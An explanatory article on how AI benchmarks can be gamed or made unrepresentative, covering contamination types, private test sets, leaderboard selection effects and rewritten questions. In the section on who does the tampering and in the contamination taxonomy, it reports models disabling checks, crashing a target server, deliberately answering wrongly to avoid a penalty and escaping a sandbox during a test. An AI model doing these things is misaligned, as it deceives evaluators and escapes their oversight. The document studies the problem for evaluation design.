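# Tamper-resistant AI evaluations and evaluations that represent real deployment

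## What makes a test hard to game, and what makes it resemble real use

An AI evaluation gives an AI system set tasks and scores the results to support a claim about the system. Most evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems on the same material. Benchmark results have influenced both funding and opinion. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces an AI winter partly to poor results on a 1987 speech benchmark, and the deep learning boom to a 2012 image classification contest.

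How much anyone can conclude from a test score depends on the test's tamper resistance and representativeness. Tamper resistance is how hard it is for a developer or a model to raise (or lower) the score without a matching change in what the test is meant to measure. Representativeness is how closely the test's tasks, tools, users and system settings match those of the deployment the score is meant to predict. Evaluators make tests harder to game by withholding the questions, rewriting them, having different parties hold the model and the questions, or isolating the environment in which the model works, but any of these steps can also make the test less representative.

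### From a score to a claim

Suppose a company is deciding whether to adopt a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop until it marks the task as done. The company's developers would give the agent bugs and feature requests from their private codebase. These are the target conditions, meaning the deployment conditions that the evaluation has to support a claim about. Before running its own trial, the company has only a number from the vendor's announcement, such as that the agent resolved 90 percent of the tasks on a public coding benchmark.

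Practitioners choose models and agent software by their scores on a popular coding benchmark, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a cleaned-up release of that benchmark. The benchmark descends from SWE-bench, whose 2,294 tasks came from accepted code changes in twelve Python projects (*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, 2026). In each task, the agent receives a project as it stood before the change and a description of the problem, and automatic tests check the agent's fix.

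*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurements, evaluations and claims, which announcements tend to conflate. "The agent passed 90 percent of the tasks" is a measurement. Interpreting that number as skill at resolving well-described problems in open-source software is an evaluation, in the paper's narrower sense of the word. "The agent will do useful work for us" is a claim, and a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. In the paper's example, success on International Math Olympiad problems is decent evidence that a system can do textbook linear algebra but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert.

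Coding benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine benchmarks from the published reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Of the eight with enough documentation to analyze, only two had an explicit statement of the capability they measure, and seven used the share of tasks passed as a main metric. The researchers add that this does not make any of the benchmarks invalid. But a pass rate alone is weak support for a claim about "coding capability".

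NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments and blocs, defines two terms from testing theory that help locate where a claim can fail. Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure, and external validity is whether its results carry over to real conditions. The company could doubt construct validity because the agent might have remembered published fixes instead of working them out. Even if the agent has real skill on tidy open-source libraries, it might still struggle in a fifteen-year-old billing system, which would be a doubt about external validity.

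Depending on the claim, the same test condition can cast doubt on the measurement itself or on whether the result carries over to real use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tight cap on how much text an agent may process. The cap spoils a measurement of general hacking ability, because the agent stops before it has shown what it can do. The same test is a sound measurement of how that agent performs under that cap, though the result may not apply to users who set a different one.

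### Who does the tampering

Developers have a motive to game benchmarks because the results also serve as marketing, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues. The most direct method is to train the model on the test questions. This is one form of contamination, the exposure of a model to test questions or answers in training or while it takes the test. Contamination can also be unintentional, because public questions end up in the web text that developers collect. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened subset of SWE-bench. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference solution or the exact problem text for some of the tasks. OpenAI's audit also found faulty tests that lower scores by rejecting correct answers. These affected at least 59.4 percent of the tasks it examined, which were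 ones that models often failed.

A developer can also make a model look better without changing it, by choosing which results to report. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists selective reporting, along with overfitting, as a persistent weakness of leaderboards. If a developer privately tests ten versions of a model and submits only the best one, the published score partly reflects luck. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. In the study by Berndt and colleagues, only two of the nine benchmarks appear in all three developers' reports. This may be innocent, but it leaves buyers with few results they can compare.

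The model under test can also tamper with an evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, holds that tasks and scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming by the model. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the agency's own test records and sorted the cheating they found into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds the answer, for instance by looking up a newer version of the same code on GitHub. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task, for instance by disabling checks that its code would fail.

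They found low rates on coding, with at least 0.1 percent of SWE-bench Verified runs succeeding through the former and 0.2 percent through the latter. But on an internal security benchmark, at least 4.8 percent of runs succeeded by crashing the target server when the task was to exploit a particular flaw. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers more recent models, found that every model monitored for this behavior attempted it at least some of the time. The institute reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful case in its published results. Models can also lower their own scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a run in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well.

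### Contamination sorted by the safeguard it defeats

Evaluators usually respond to leaked questions by using a private held-out set, which they withhold from developers and the public. In *Benchmark Contamination* (August 2026), Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato argue that this closes one of five routes to contamination. Their taxonomy orders the types of contamination by the remedy each one survives.

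A private test set prevents direct contamination, where the test item itself reaches the training data, whether verbatim, paraphrased or translated. Derivative contamination can still occur when the question is secret but the material behind it is not, as when an evaluator builds a secret coding task from a bug fix that has been on the web for years. Controlling where the material comes from prevents this, but temporal contamination remains possible if the matter being asked about was settled before the model's training ended, because the model can recall the outcome instead of predicting or deriving it. Evaluators can prevent that by using tasks about events after training ended.

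Even a wholly new item can be subject to distributional contamination, which occurs when the item follows a pattern so common in training that the model can complete it without the skill being tested. Evaluators can check for this by renaming things, changing numbers or adding irrelevant clauses, and seeing whether the score changes. None of these remedies prevents acquired contamination, in which the model gets the answer during the test. The answer may be in the test environment, for example in a version history that contains the later fix, or on the open web. In the extreme case, the model breaks out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which an agent acts during a test. In July 2026, models broke out during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into another company's systems, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key. Because acquired contamination depends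 on what happens in a particular run, a benchmark's designers cannot rule it out in advance for everyone who will use the benchmark.

The scheme helps show what a benchmark's protections guard against. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) divides its 1,865 tasks into 731 public ones, 858 withheld ones, and 276 from the private code of startups. Withholding the 858 blocks direct contamination, but only the startup set uses proprietary code, so the fixes behind the withheld tasks may well be public. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has experts write new tasks so that no reference solution is public, and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Neither measure would stop an agent from finding an answer left in the test environment.

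Angulo and colleagues define the five types by what they survive and do not estimate how much each inflates scores in practice, so "one out of five" does not mean a fifth of the problem. They have not yet tried the taxonomy on a broad set of documented cases. When two outside coders applied it to published evaluation reports, they agreed poorly on acquired contamination, often over whether the category applied at all. The taxonomy deliberately excludes grader gaming, because fixing it requires a better scorer, which isolation cannot provide. The audit's clearest result is that 5 percent of the 38 documents fully reported a control against direct contamination, and none addressed all five types.

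### Four ways to resemble real use

Task descriptions in *SWE-Bench Pro* were expanded to specify every detail an agent needs to pass the tests. That is fair to the agent, but few developers write such complete requests. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that SWE-bench tasks are also selected for a clearly filed issue and a cleanly merged fix, whereas developers also ask agents to design interfaces or choose between architectures. Some newer benchmarks, such as SWE-Atlas, deliberately include underspecified tasks.

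Differences in the environment and tools can raise or lower an agent's score. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe that sandboxed tasks leave out the complications of real work, which inflates the agent's score, while a capable agent may fail a test because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit that a person would clear in seconds. In the evaluation logs that Kirgis and colleagues surveyed, supplying a missing tool frequently improved performance by more than 10 percent.

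System settings cover everything between the model and the task. The most important is the harness, the software that gives a model its prompts, tools and limits during a test and records what it does. Some researchers call the part that turns the model into an agent a scaffold. Gorinova and colleagues compiled leaderboard entries for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model scored 58.0 percent in Anthropic's own Claude Code and 79.8 percent in a product called ForgeCode. The researchers work for a tool vendor and have some interest in showing that tools matter, and the makers of the top entries may have tuned them to the benchmark, but a gap of nearly 22 points is hard to dismiss. If the company plans to run the agent in different software from the vendor's test, the announced 90 percent doesn't measure the system it will use.

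Most benchmarks use fixed prompts and involve no users who might clarify a request, lose patience or accept a bad answer. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the inability to capture how people rely on and interpret AI output as perhaps the biggest weakness of benchmarking. Randomized trials that give some people access to an AI system and withhold it from others can capture this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) rates these trials as more relevant to deployment decisions, though they must meet a higher standard of design and inference.

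### Where a protection meets a condition of use

Each common protection touches at least one of these lines.

| Protection | What it obstructs | Condition of use it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy: withholding the questions | Training on the test items | Tasks: the private pool may differ from the buyer's work, and the buyer cannot inspect it to find out |
| Rewriting: altering or regenerating questions | Recall of known items and familiar patterns | Tasks: wording, context or difficulty may drift from real requests |
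| Remote running: model and questions belong to different parties and meet over a network or on a third machine | Leaks of the questions to the developer, or of the model to the evaluator | System settings: model version, context length, safeguards and available tools |
| Sandboxing: isolating the agent's environment | Looking up answers, and interference with outside systems | Environment and tools: internet, software packages, live services and other people |

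Every row includes the word "may" because a protection reduces validity only if it changes a condition of deployment and performance depends on that condition. Validity here means how well the score supports a claim about the target conditions.

Tamper resistance and representativeness do not inherently conflict. A leaked test is a poor guide to real use, because a company's own bugs have no published fixes for the agent to remember. Some protections improve both properties. Removing future commits from a project's version history stops the agent from looking up the fix there, and it also matches the situation of a working developer, for whom the fix does not exist yet.

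Internet access is harder to decide on, because an agent with a live connection can find the benchmark's answers but can also read a library's documentation, as it would at work. NAAIMES advises evaluators to disable access "where not essential". Doing so doesn't make the test less realistic if the tasks need only the files provided, but it does if the company's agent would look things up all day. If the company forbids its agents to go online, the test without internet access is more representative. Isolation can also leave signs of an artificial setting, which matters if a model recognizes that it is in a test and behaves differently.

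The two aims conflict often enough that researchers treat the trade-off as a design choice. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) lists "realism versus control" as a dimension of benchmark validity. Tasks taken from raw code changes are closest to real development, but their descriptions may give away the solution. At the realistic extreme, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. They accept that nobody can repeat such a run exactly, and that on the open internet it is hard to tell competence from a lucky search.

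Whether a changed condition matters also depends on the decision the test informs. A company that needs to know how many bugs the agent will fix should care about any shift in the score. If it only has to choose between two agents, a restriction that lowers both scores equally does no harm. But the effects may not be equal. Gorinova and colleagues cite work in which the same scaffold made three to seven times better use of its token budget with some models than with others. A harness that suits one agent better could therefore reverse the ranking, even on a test that nobody has gamed.

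## Keeping the questions secret

A private held-out set works only as long as its questions stay secret. The evaluator has to enter them into the model under test, at a minimum, and how much secrecy helps depends on who can see them.

### Who holds which questions

A benchmark with a private held-out set can have up to three sets of questions. Anyone can download the public practice set, which lets developers see what the questions look like and check that their harness works. The evaluator doesn't publish the semi-private set but tests models on other companies' servers with it, so those companies receive the text of the questions. A fully private set never leaves machines that the evaluator controls, so the developer has to hand over a copy of the model. Many commercial models are available only through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on the company's servers. When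 a vendor announces such a model's score on a "private" benchmark, the set was probably semi-private.

FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, combines different levels of access. Epoch AI, the research organization that runs it, has published 12 of the 338 problems and normally reports scores on the others. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the problems.

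Evaluators may also limit how often a developer can submit, because every score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a developer could submit answers to 300 yes-or-no questions as often as it liked and see the exact score each time. By changing one answer per attempt, it could work out the answer key in about 300 attempts. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues describe how Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, splits its tests to prevent this. Entrants get feedback while they develop their systems, but the final ranking depends on a hidden set.

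### How secrecy wears away

Truong and colleagues conclude that AI benchmarks need stricter secrecy than human exams, because a company that runs a model behind an API receives every question in full and can log it, while people who sit an exam remember a few questions at best. They present training on logged questions as a risk and give no confirmed case of it. Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards on unpublished questions, blocks models that may already have received the prompts through an API. A secure enclave, hardware that hides data from the machine's operator, could also prevent such leaks.

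Repeated testing can teach developers what a test is like even if no question comes up twice. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users type a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Users write the prompts during the test, so nobody can leak them in advance. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the test data. To measure how much this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, with limited benefit on other tasks.

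Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. Those are good reasons not to assume that the gain would be the same size on the live leaderboard. The experiment still suggests that practice on one kind of prompt can raise scores on new prompts of the same kind, which is the distributional contamination described earlier.

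Funders and developers may also have access to the questions by agreement. In January 2025 a dispute broke out over OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, on which its o3 model had just set a record. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and had access to the statements and solutions except for a 50-question holdout set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed only Epoch AI would use them.

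OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. It said that it had not used them to guide o3's development, and even the critical post *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* treats a breach of the agreement as unlikely. Still, the main thing preventing OpenAI from training on the problems to raise its score was a promise. A developer that holds the questions could also benefit without training on them, for example by choosing the version of its model that scores best on them.

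The holdout set was meant to deal with this, but accounts of it differ. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote that OpenAI would own and see the holdout's problem statements too, with Epoch AI withholding only the solutions. If so, the holdout was semi-private, since a company with the statements could pay mathematicians to solve them. Even a completely secret holdout of 50 questions could detect only large differences. If a model scored around 25 percent, its scores on the holdout and on the other 250 questions would have to differ by about 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

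### Gaming that needs no leak

Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true accuracy of 60 percent, and tests each version on a secret set of 300 questions. The standard error of each score, or the typical size of its chance variation, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 300), which is about 2.8 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 27 scores will on average be about 2 standard errors above the true accuracy, at nearly 66 percent. A developer that publishes the highest score will therefore overstate the model's accuracy by 5 to 6 points on average, even if nobody has seen any of the questions.

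This gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.6 points for two versions to 4.4 for ten and 7.1 for a hundred. The gain would be half as large on a test with four times as many questions.

Independence is a strong assumption, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right. Luck that all the versions share changes their scores equally, so the developer can't gain from it by picking the highest-scoring version. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 2.8 points.

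In practice, versions also differ in quality, so the developer who picks the top score is partly picking a better model. If the versions' true accuracies vary about as much as the chance errors do, the winner will score about 8 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will come from higher true accuracy. A second test on fresh questions would show how much of the lead is real, because the part due to luck probably wouldn't recur.

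Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that providers could publish only their best result. Doing so violates the Arena's statistical model, which assumes unbiased sampling. To see how much noise providers could exploit, the researchers entered the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between.

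Arena replied that the two identical entries had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but a provider that can choose which score to publish can benefit from the noise by publishing the higher one.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena points out that such results depend on how much variation the researchers assume, and estimates a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models. Arena's estimate seems the better guide to the gain from luck alone when there are thousands of votes. But the identical entries had margins of about 20 points either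 way, and if those are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 such entries would gain about 20 points by luck.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban providers from withdrawing scores and to cap the number of variants each provider can test at once, for example at three, but Arena did neither. Its rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let providers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model. A score based on votes from before a model's release now counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and has logged changes to its methods since July 2025.

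Another rule covers providers that test one model and release a different one. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's statement that Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference. A provider that wants a score listed before general release must now confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

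Fresh votes should remove most of the luck from a published score, but not the effect of choosing the variant that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this selection a benefit because it helps providers find their best models. For a buyer, the benefit depends on whether its users want the same things as the voters.

### Whether private benchmarks last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested on 60 text benchmarks whether private ones stay informative for longer, as one might expect if secrecy keeps scores honest. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score so close together that the test can't reliably tell them apart. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the scores are bunched. On the mathematics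 benchmark MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, which gives an index of 0.92.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The researchers found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. A benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently.

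I would put little weight on the public-private comparison, because only four of the benchmarks were private.

Even if none of the four benchmarks had been saturated, a simple count would not have settled the matter, because four benchmarks drawn at the overall saturation rate would all be unsaturated about 7 percent of the time. The study did not find a difference, but this does not show that there is none. It also compares benchmarks at one point in time rather than tracking how fast each one saturated.

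The index doesn't measure inflated scores either. Models can bunch at the top of a secret test because they have all mastered the skill, which secrecy isn't meant to prevent. Conversely, if one developer trains on a public test and its rivals don't, the scores may spread out and make the benchmark look healthier. Scores can also bunch well below the maximum. LiveBench, which is updated regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 with top scores around 79 percent.

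The finding about test size also needs careful interpretation. The standard error in the index is larger for small tests, so a small test will tend to look more saturated even if the models differ just as much. This is still a disadvantage for anyone trying to choose between models, and it applies to many private sets. The study supports the researchers' advice not to rely on secrecy alone, but it provides little evidence about whether secrecy prevents cheating.

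### What a secret set tends to leave out

Secret questions are expensive because the evaluator has to commission new ones, pay experts to check them and replace any that leak. Private sets are therefore often small. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 41 private problems. If a model can solve half of such problems, its score will have a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points. A small set also covers fewer kinds of work. If a company has code in six languages, a private coding benchmark may include only a handful of tasks like its own.

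Evaluators also favor questions that a program can mark. Public benchmarks use such questions too, but keeping questions secret is a further reason to use them, because every human marker is another person who sees the questions. Favoring them leaves out work whose quality is a matter of judgment, such as making a design that will be easy to maintain.

The same pressure exists in a related project that needs no secret answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a set of unsolved problems, notes that a computer can often verify only one side of a statement. For example, a program might be able to confirm that a proposed object has the required property, but not that no such object exists. Nobody can leak a solution that doesn't exist yet, but Epoch AI has to retire each problem once someone solves it, and it doesn't report percentage scores for individual systems.

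Fixed questions also become outdated as software libraries change and people start asking models for different things. This happens to public sets too, but outsiders can see it happening. A recent change at Arena suggests how much the source of the questions matters. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 the site has turned 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models. The prompts in these chats tend to be longer and harder than those from people who came to compare models, and more of them involve coding. An evaluator who wrote a secret set from either group's prompts would therefore represent the other group less well.

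Outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, and this drawback of secrecy is the hardest to reduce. In June 2026, about a year and a half after FrontierMath's release, Epoch AI published an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Until then, people who relied on the scores had little chance of finding those errors themselves. Publishing questions lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find them. The faulty tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified had been open to inspection all along.

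### Private content with a public design

Truong and colleagues propose a way to recover some of that outside scrutiny. They divide a benchmark into content and design. The content includes the questions, answer key and scoring rules, and the evaluator should keep it private and refresh it. The design is what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so, and the evaluator should publish all of it.

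Their main precedent is the SAT, the US college admission test. The College Board keeps live questions confidential and supervises the exam, but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades across demographic groups. A university can therefore judge whether the score is useful without seeing the live questions. The other close precedent is NIST's face recognition testing, to which any vendor can submit an algorithm. NIST often keeps its test images secret even after an evaluation ends, but publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias.

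Truong and colleagues also draw on economic theory. They cite a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting several measures. Under certain conditions, this leads the people being judged to spread their effort across the measures instead of concentrating on one. But other work they cite found that hiding the rules can backfire, for example when the evaluator doesn't know what those being judged believe the rules are. These models concern contracts and automated classifiers, so they apply to AI benchmarks only by analogy.

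The proposal is sensible, and it would at least let the company from the previous section learn which languages and kinds of task a private benchmark covers. It is less clear where to draw the line between content and design. The paper lists the rule for combining results into one score as private content, but its conclusion calls for public scoring methods. Buyers need to know how the evaluator combined the results, because an average over bug fixes and new features is of little use to a buyer who only wants bug fixes. Hiding the rule also wouldn't stop a developer from picking the best of 27 scores.

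The value of a published design also depends on the evidence it includes. The strongest evidence for the SAT comes from comparing scores with later grades. An AI benchmark would need a similar comparison between scores and results in deployment, even if its questions were carefully described. Truong and colleagues argue from examples and don't test whether benchmarks with this split better predict performance in real use.

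Both precedents also depend on controlling where the test happens. SAT candidates sit in a supervised room, and face recognition vendors send their algorithms to NIST. An evaluator who tests a company's commercial model through an API lacks this control and sends the private content to that company.

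## Rewriting, generating and renewing the questions

An evaluator who expects questions to leak can try to make the leaked versions useless by changing the questions. The cheapest way is to paraphrase an old question or swap its numbers or facts. A program can also generate questions from a template, and an evaluator with a steady supply of new material can replace questions on a schedule. Reusing old questions is tempting because new ones are expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written science questions, at more than $120,000, or roughly $270 per question.

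### One question rewritten two ways

Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 20 new versions of a question from ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. The original question is "Which statement best describes the effect of the Sun on the oceans?", and the correct option is that the Sun influences the formation of waves.

One rewrite replaces words with synonyms, so the question asks which statement "best outlines the impact of the Sun on the oceans". The options and the answer stay the same. The synonyms preserve the meaning, but a model that has memorized the original may well recognize the new version.

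Another rewrite, called mimicking, is a question about "the role of the Moon on ocean tides", and its answer is that the Moon's gravity influences tidal movements. A memorized answer about waves doesn't help with this question, but a model could have learned one fact and not the other, so the two questions don't test quite the same knowledge. A third version is about how solar radiation, currents and temperature gradients interact to affect the global climate, which is well beyond grade school.

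Automatic rewriting can also introduce errors. One rewrite of "At what age can you vote?" added that the voter was in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. In another case, the model produced a question about how contemporary ethics defines moral wrong, and a human expert judged its answer key incorrect. Philosophers disagree about that definition, so the question may have no correct answer. Paying someone to catch such errors uses up part of the money saved by not writing new questions.

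### Fidelity and contamination resistance

Sun and colleagues measure two properties of a rewrite. Fidelity is how often a model that has not trained on the benchmark gets the same result on the rewritten question as on the original. Contamination resistance is how often a model's result on the rewritten question stays the same after the model trains on the originals.

Let D be the original benchmark, with n questions, and Dˢ the version produced by rewriting strategy S. M is a clean model, and Mᴰ is the same model after training on D. R(M, D) is a list of n ones and zeros that records which questions the model got right. H(x, y) is the share of positions at which two such lists differ, known as the normalized Hamming distance. Then:

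Fidelity(S) = 1 − H(R(M, D), R(M, Dˢ))

Resistance(S) = 1 − H(R(M, Dˢ), R(Mᴰ, Dˢ))

A resistance of 0.9 means that training on the original questions changed the result on one in ten of the rewritten questions. Leaving the benchmark unchanged gives a fidelity of exactly 1, but resistance may be poor. Replacing arithmetic problems with history questions could give high resistance but would lose fidelity.

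Earlier studies judged rewritten tests by average accuracy. Some counted a rewrite as a success if a contaminated model's score fell, but the score also falls if the rewrite makes the questions harder. Others checked whether the contaminated model's score on the rewritten test matched a clean model's score on the original. Suppose the clean model gets only questions 1 and 2 of five right on the original, and the contaminated model gets only questions 4 and 5 right after the rewrite. Both score 40 percent, but their results differ on four of the five questions. The matching averages would not show that the test now measures something different.

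Matching results question by question also has a drawback, because some results agree by chance. If a model scores 60 percent on each of two unrelated tests, its results will agree on about 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the paired questions. A fidelity of 0.69 is therefore much closer to chance than it looks. Fidelity is also stricter than some evaluators need. To estimate a model's average skill, they only need new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, as in a matched set, even if the model gets different ones right. Sun and colleagues accept that low fidelity doesn't make a benchmark bad, and treat it as a sign that people should check the rewritten questions.

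### What the rewrites achieved

To find models that had not been trained on the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran three contamination detectors on 14 open models and kept the 10 that passed every check. These had 3 to 34 billion parameters. The five benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (truthfulness), GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and RepliQA (questions about invented people and places). Of the 20 rewriting strategies, 16 were meant to preserve meaning and four to change it.

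The researchers then contaminated each model in two ways. For mild contamination, they mixed the benchmark with 20,000 ordinary training examples and trained the model on the mixture for one pass, to imitate an accidental leak. For intensive contamination, they trained it on the benchmark alone for three passes, as a developer might do to cheat. Contamination often raised scores a lot. The TruthfulQA score of Vicuna 7B, one of the smaller models, rose by 30 points after mild contamination and 54 after intensive contamination.

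These are the average results on MMLU for a selection of the rewrites.

| Rewrite | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original questions) | 1.000 | 0.882 | 0.852 |
| Synonym replacement | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.865 |
| MPA (six meaning-preserving changes combined) | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.889 |
| Mimicking | 0.696 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
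| Analysis extension (a question about how concepts relate) | 0.666 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

Light edits left the questions nearly as vulnerable as before. MPA did better, but its fidelity was as low as that of the rewrites that change the meaning, partly because it adds wrong answer options. In the conference version of the paper, Sun and colleagues conclude that no meaning-preserving rewrite significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks, while meaning-changing ones "sacrifice fidelity for resistance". They could test the four meaning-changing rewrites only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where all four significantly improved resistance and had fidelity between 0.66 and 0.77.

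MPA produced significant gains on MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA, though not on every benchmark. ARC-Challenge had little room for improvement because its original questions already had a resistance of 0.923 under mild contamination. Even significant gains could be small in practice. On TruthfulQA, intensive contamination changed the results on 27.5 percent of questions after the MPA rewrite, compared with 31.3 percent without it.

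Translating RepliQA into Chinese seems to contradict the conclusion, because it raised resistance under mild contamination from 0.709 to 0.966, with a fidelity of 0.962. But high fidelity is easy to get here, because clean models fail nearly all of the questions and a failure on both versions counts as agreement. The questions are about invented people, so models can't know the answers without reading the source text. One model gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, which means it scored at most about 7 percent before. The resistance figure is more informative. It suggests that these models could rarely use answers memorized in English when the question came in Chinese.

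Resistance is also affected by changes unrelated to memorized answers. After mild contamination, Vicuna 7B failed 22 percent of the GSM8K problems it had previously solved, even though it had just trained on them. The training had apparently disrupted the model's existing abilities, which rewriting the questions could not prevent.

The models in the study are small and old by current standards, and they saw the benchmark in a short final round of training rather than in a huge body of web text. All the questions were short, and GPT-4o wrote the new versions. A stronger rewriter might preserve difficulty better, and a stronger model taking the test might recognize more of the rewritten questions. For the company choosing a coding agent, the study is a reason to distrust a leaked benchmark whose publisher has only reworded the bug reports.

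### Questions from a template

A template separates the structure of a question from its details, so that a program can fill in new details and work out the answer. In one GSM8K problem, Jen does 16 triple-flips, Tyler turns over in the air half as many times as Jen, and the solver must find how many double-flips Tyler did. Jen turns over 48 times and Tyler 24, so the answer is 12. If Jen does n triple-flips, the answer is 3n/4. A program could set n to 20 and get 15, but setting it to 18 would give 13.5 double-flips, so the template needs a rule that n must be a multiple of four.

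*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) proposes that such a generator should make new questions with little effort, test the same abilities at the same difficulty as the old questions, and give no advantage to a model that has seen earlier ones. Its example is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter of a text by a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A program can produce endless new texts to encode, and the language models tested in the paper performed poorly on them.

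The cipher is a good defense against memorized answers, but a developer can generate practice questions as easily as the evaluator can. The English alphabet allows only 25 shifts, and a model that has practiced them all will do well on texts it has never seen. That would be a real skill, though a narrow one that few users need. An agent that can run code could also decode the text with a short program, and the test would then no longer measure the same ability.

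Templates suit logic puzzles and arithmetic because a program can guarantee that the answer is correct. They are harder to apply to a bug in a large codebase. A program could rename the functions and change the constants, but the fix would have the same structure, and a more thorough change might break the software. Generated questions are therefore most useful for testing a well-defined skill. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on a company's bug reports needs questions that more closely resemble those reports.

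### Renewal on a schedule

Evaluators can turn newly published material into questions that no existing model has trained on. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) combines this approach with templates in a benchmark of 18 tasks across six categories, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. In a proofreading task, a program inserts common typing errors into the abstracts of recent scientific papers, and the model has to correct them without changing anything else. People ask models for this kind of help, and the original abstract serves as the answer key.

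The plan for LiveBench was to replace an average of one sixth of the questions in each update, and so the whole benchmark about every six months. The newest questions would stay private for a month. White and colleagues choose which tasks to replace mainly by their age and how easy they have become.

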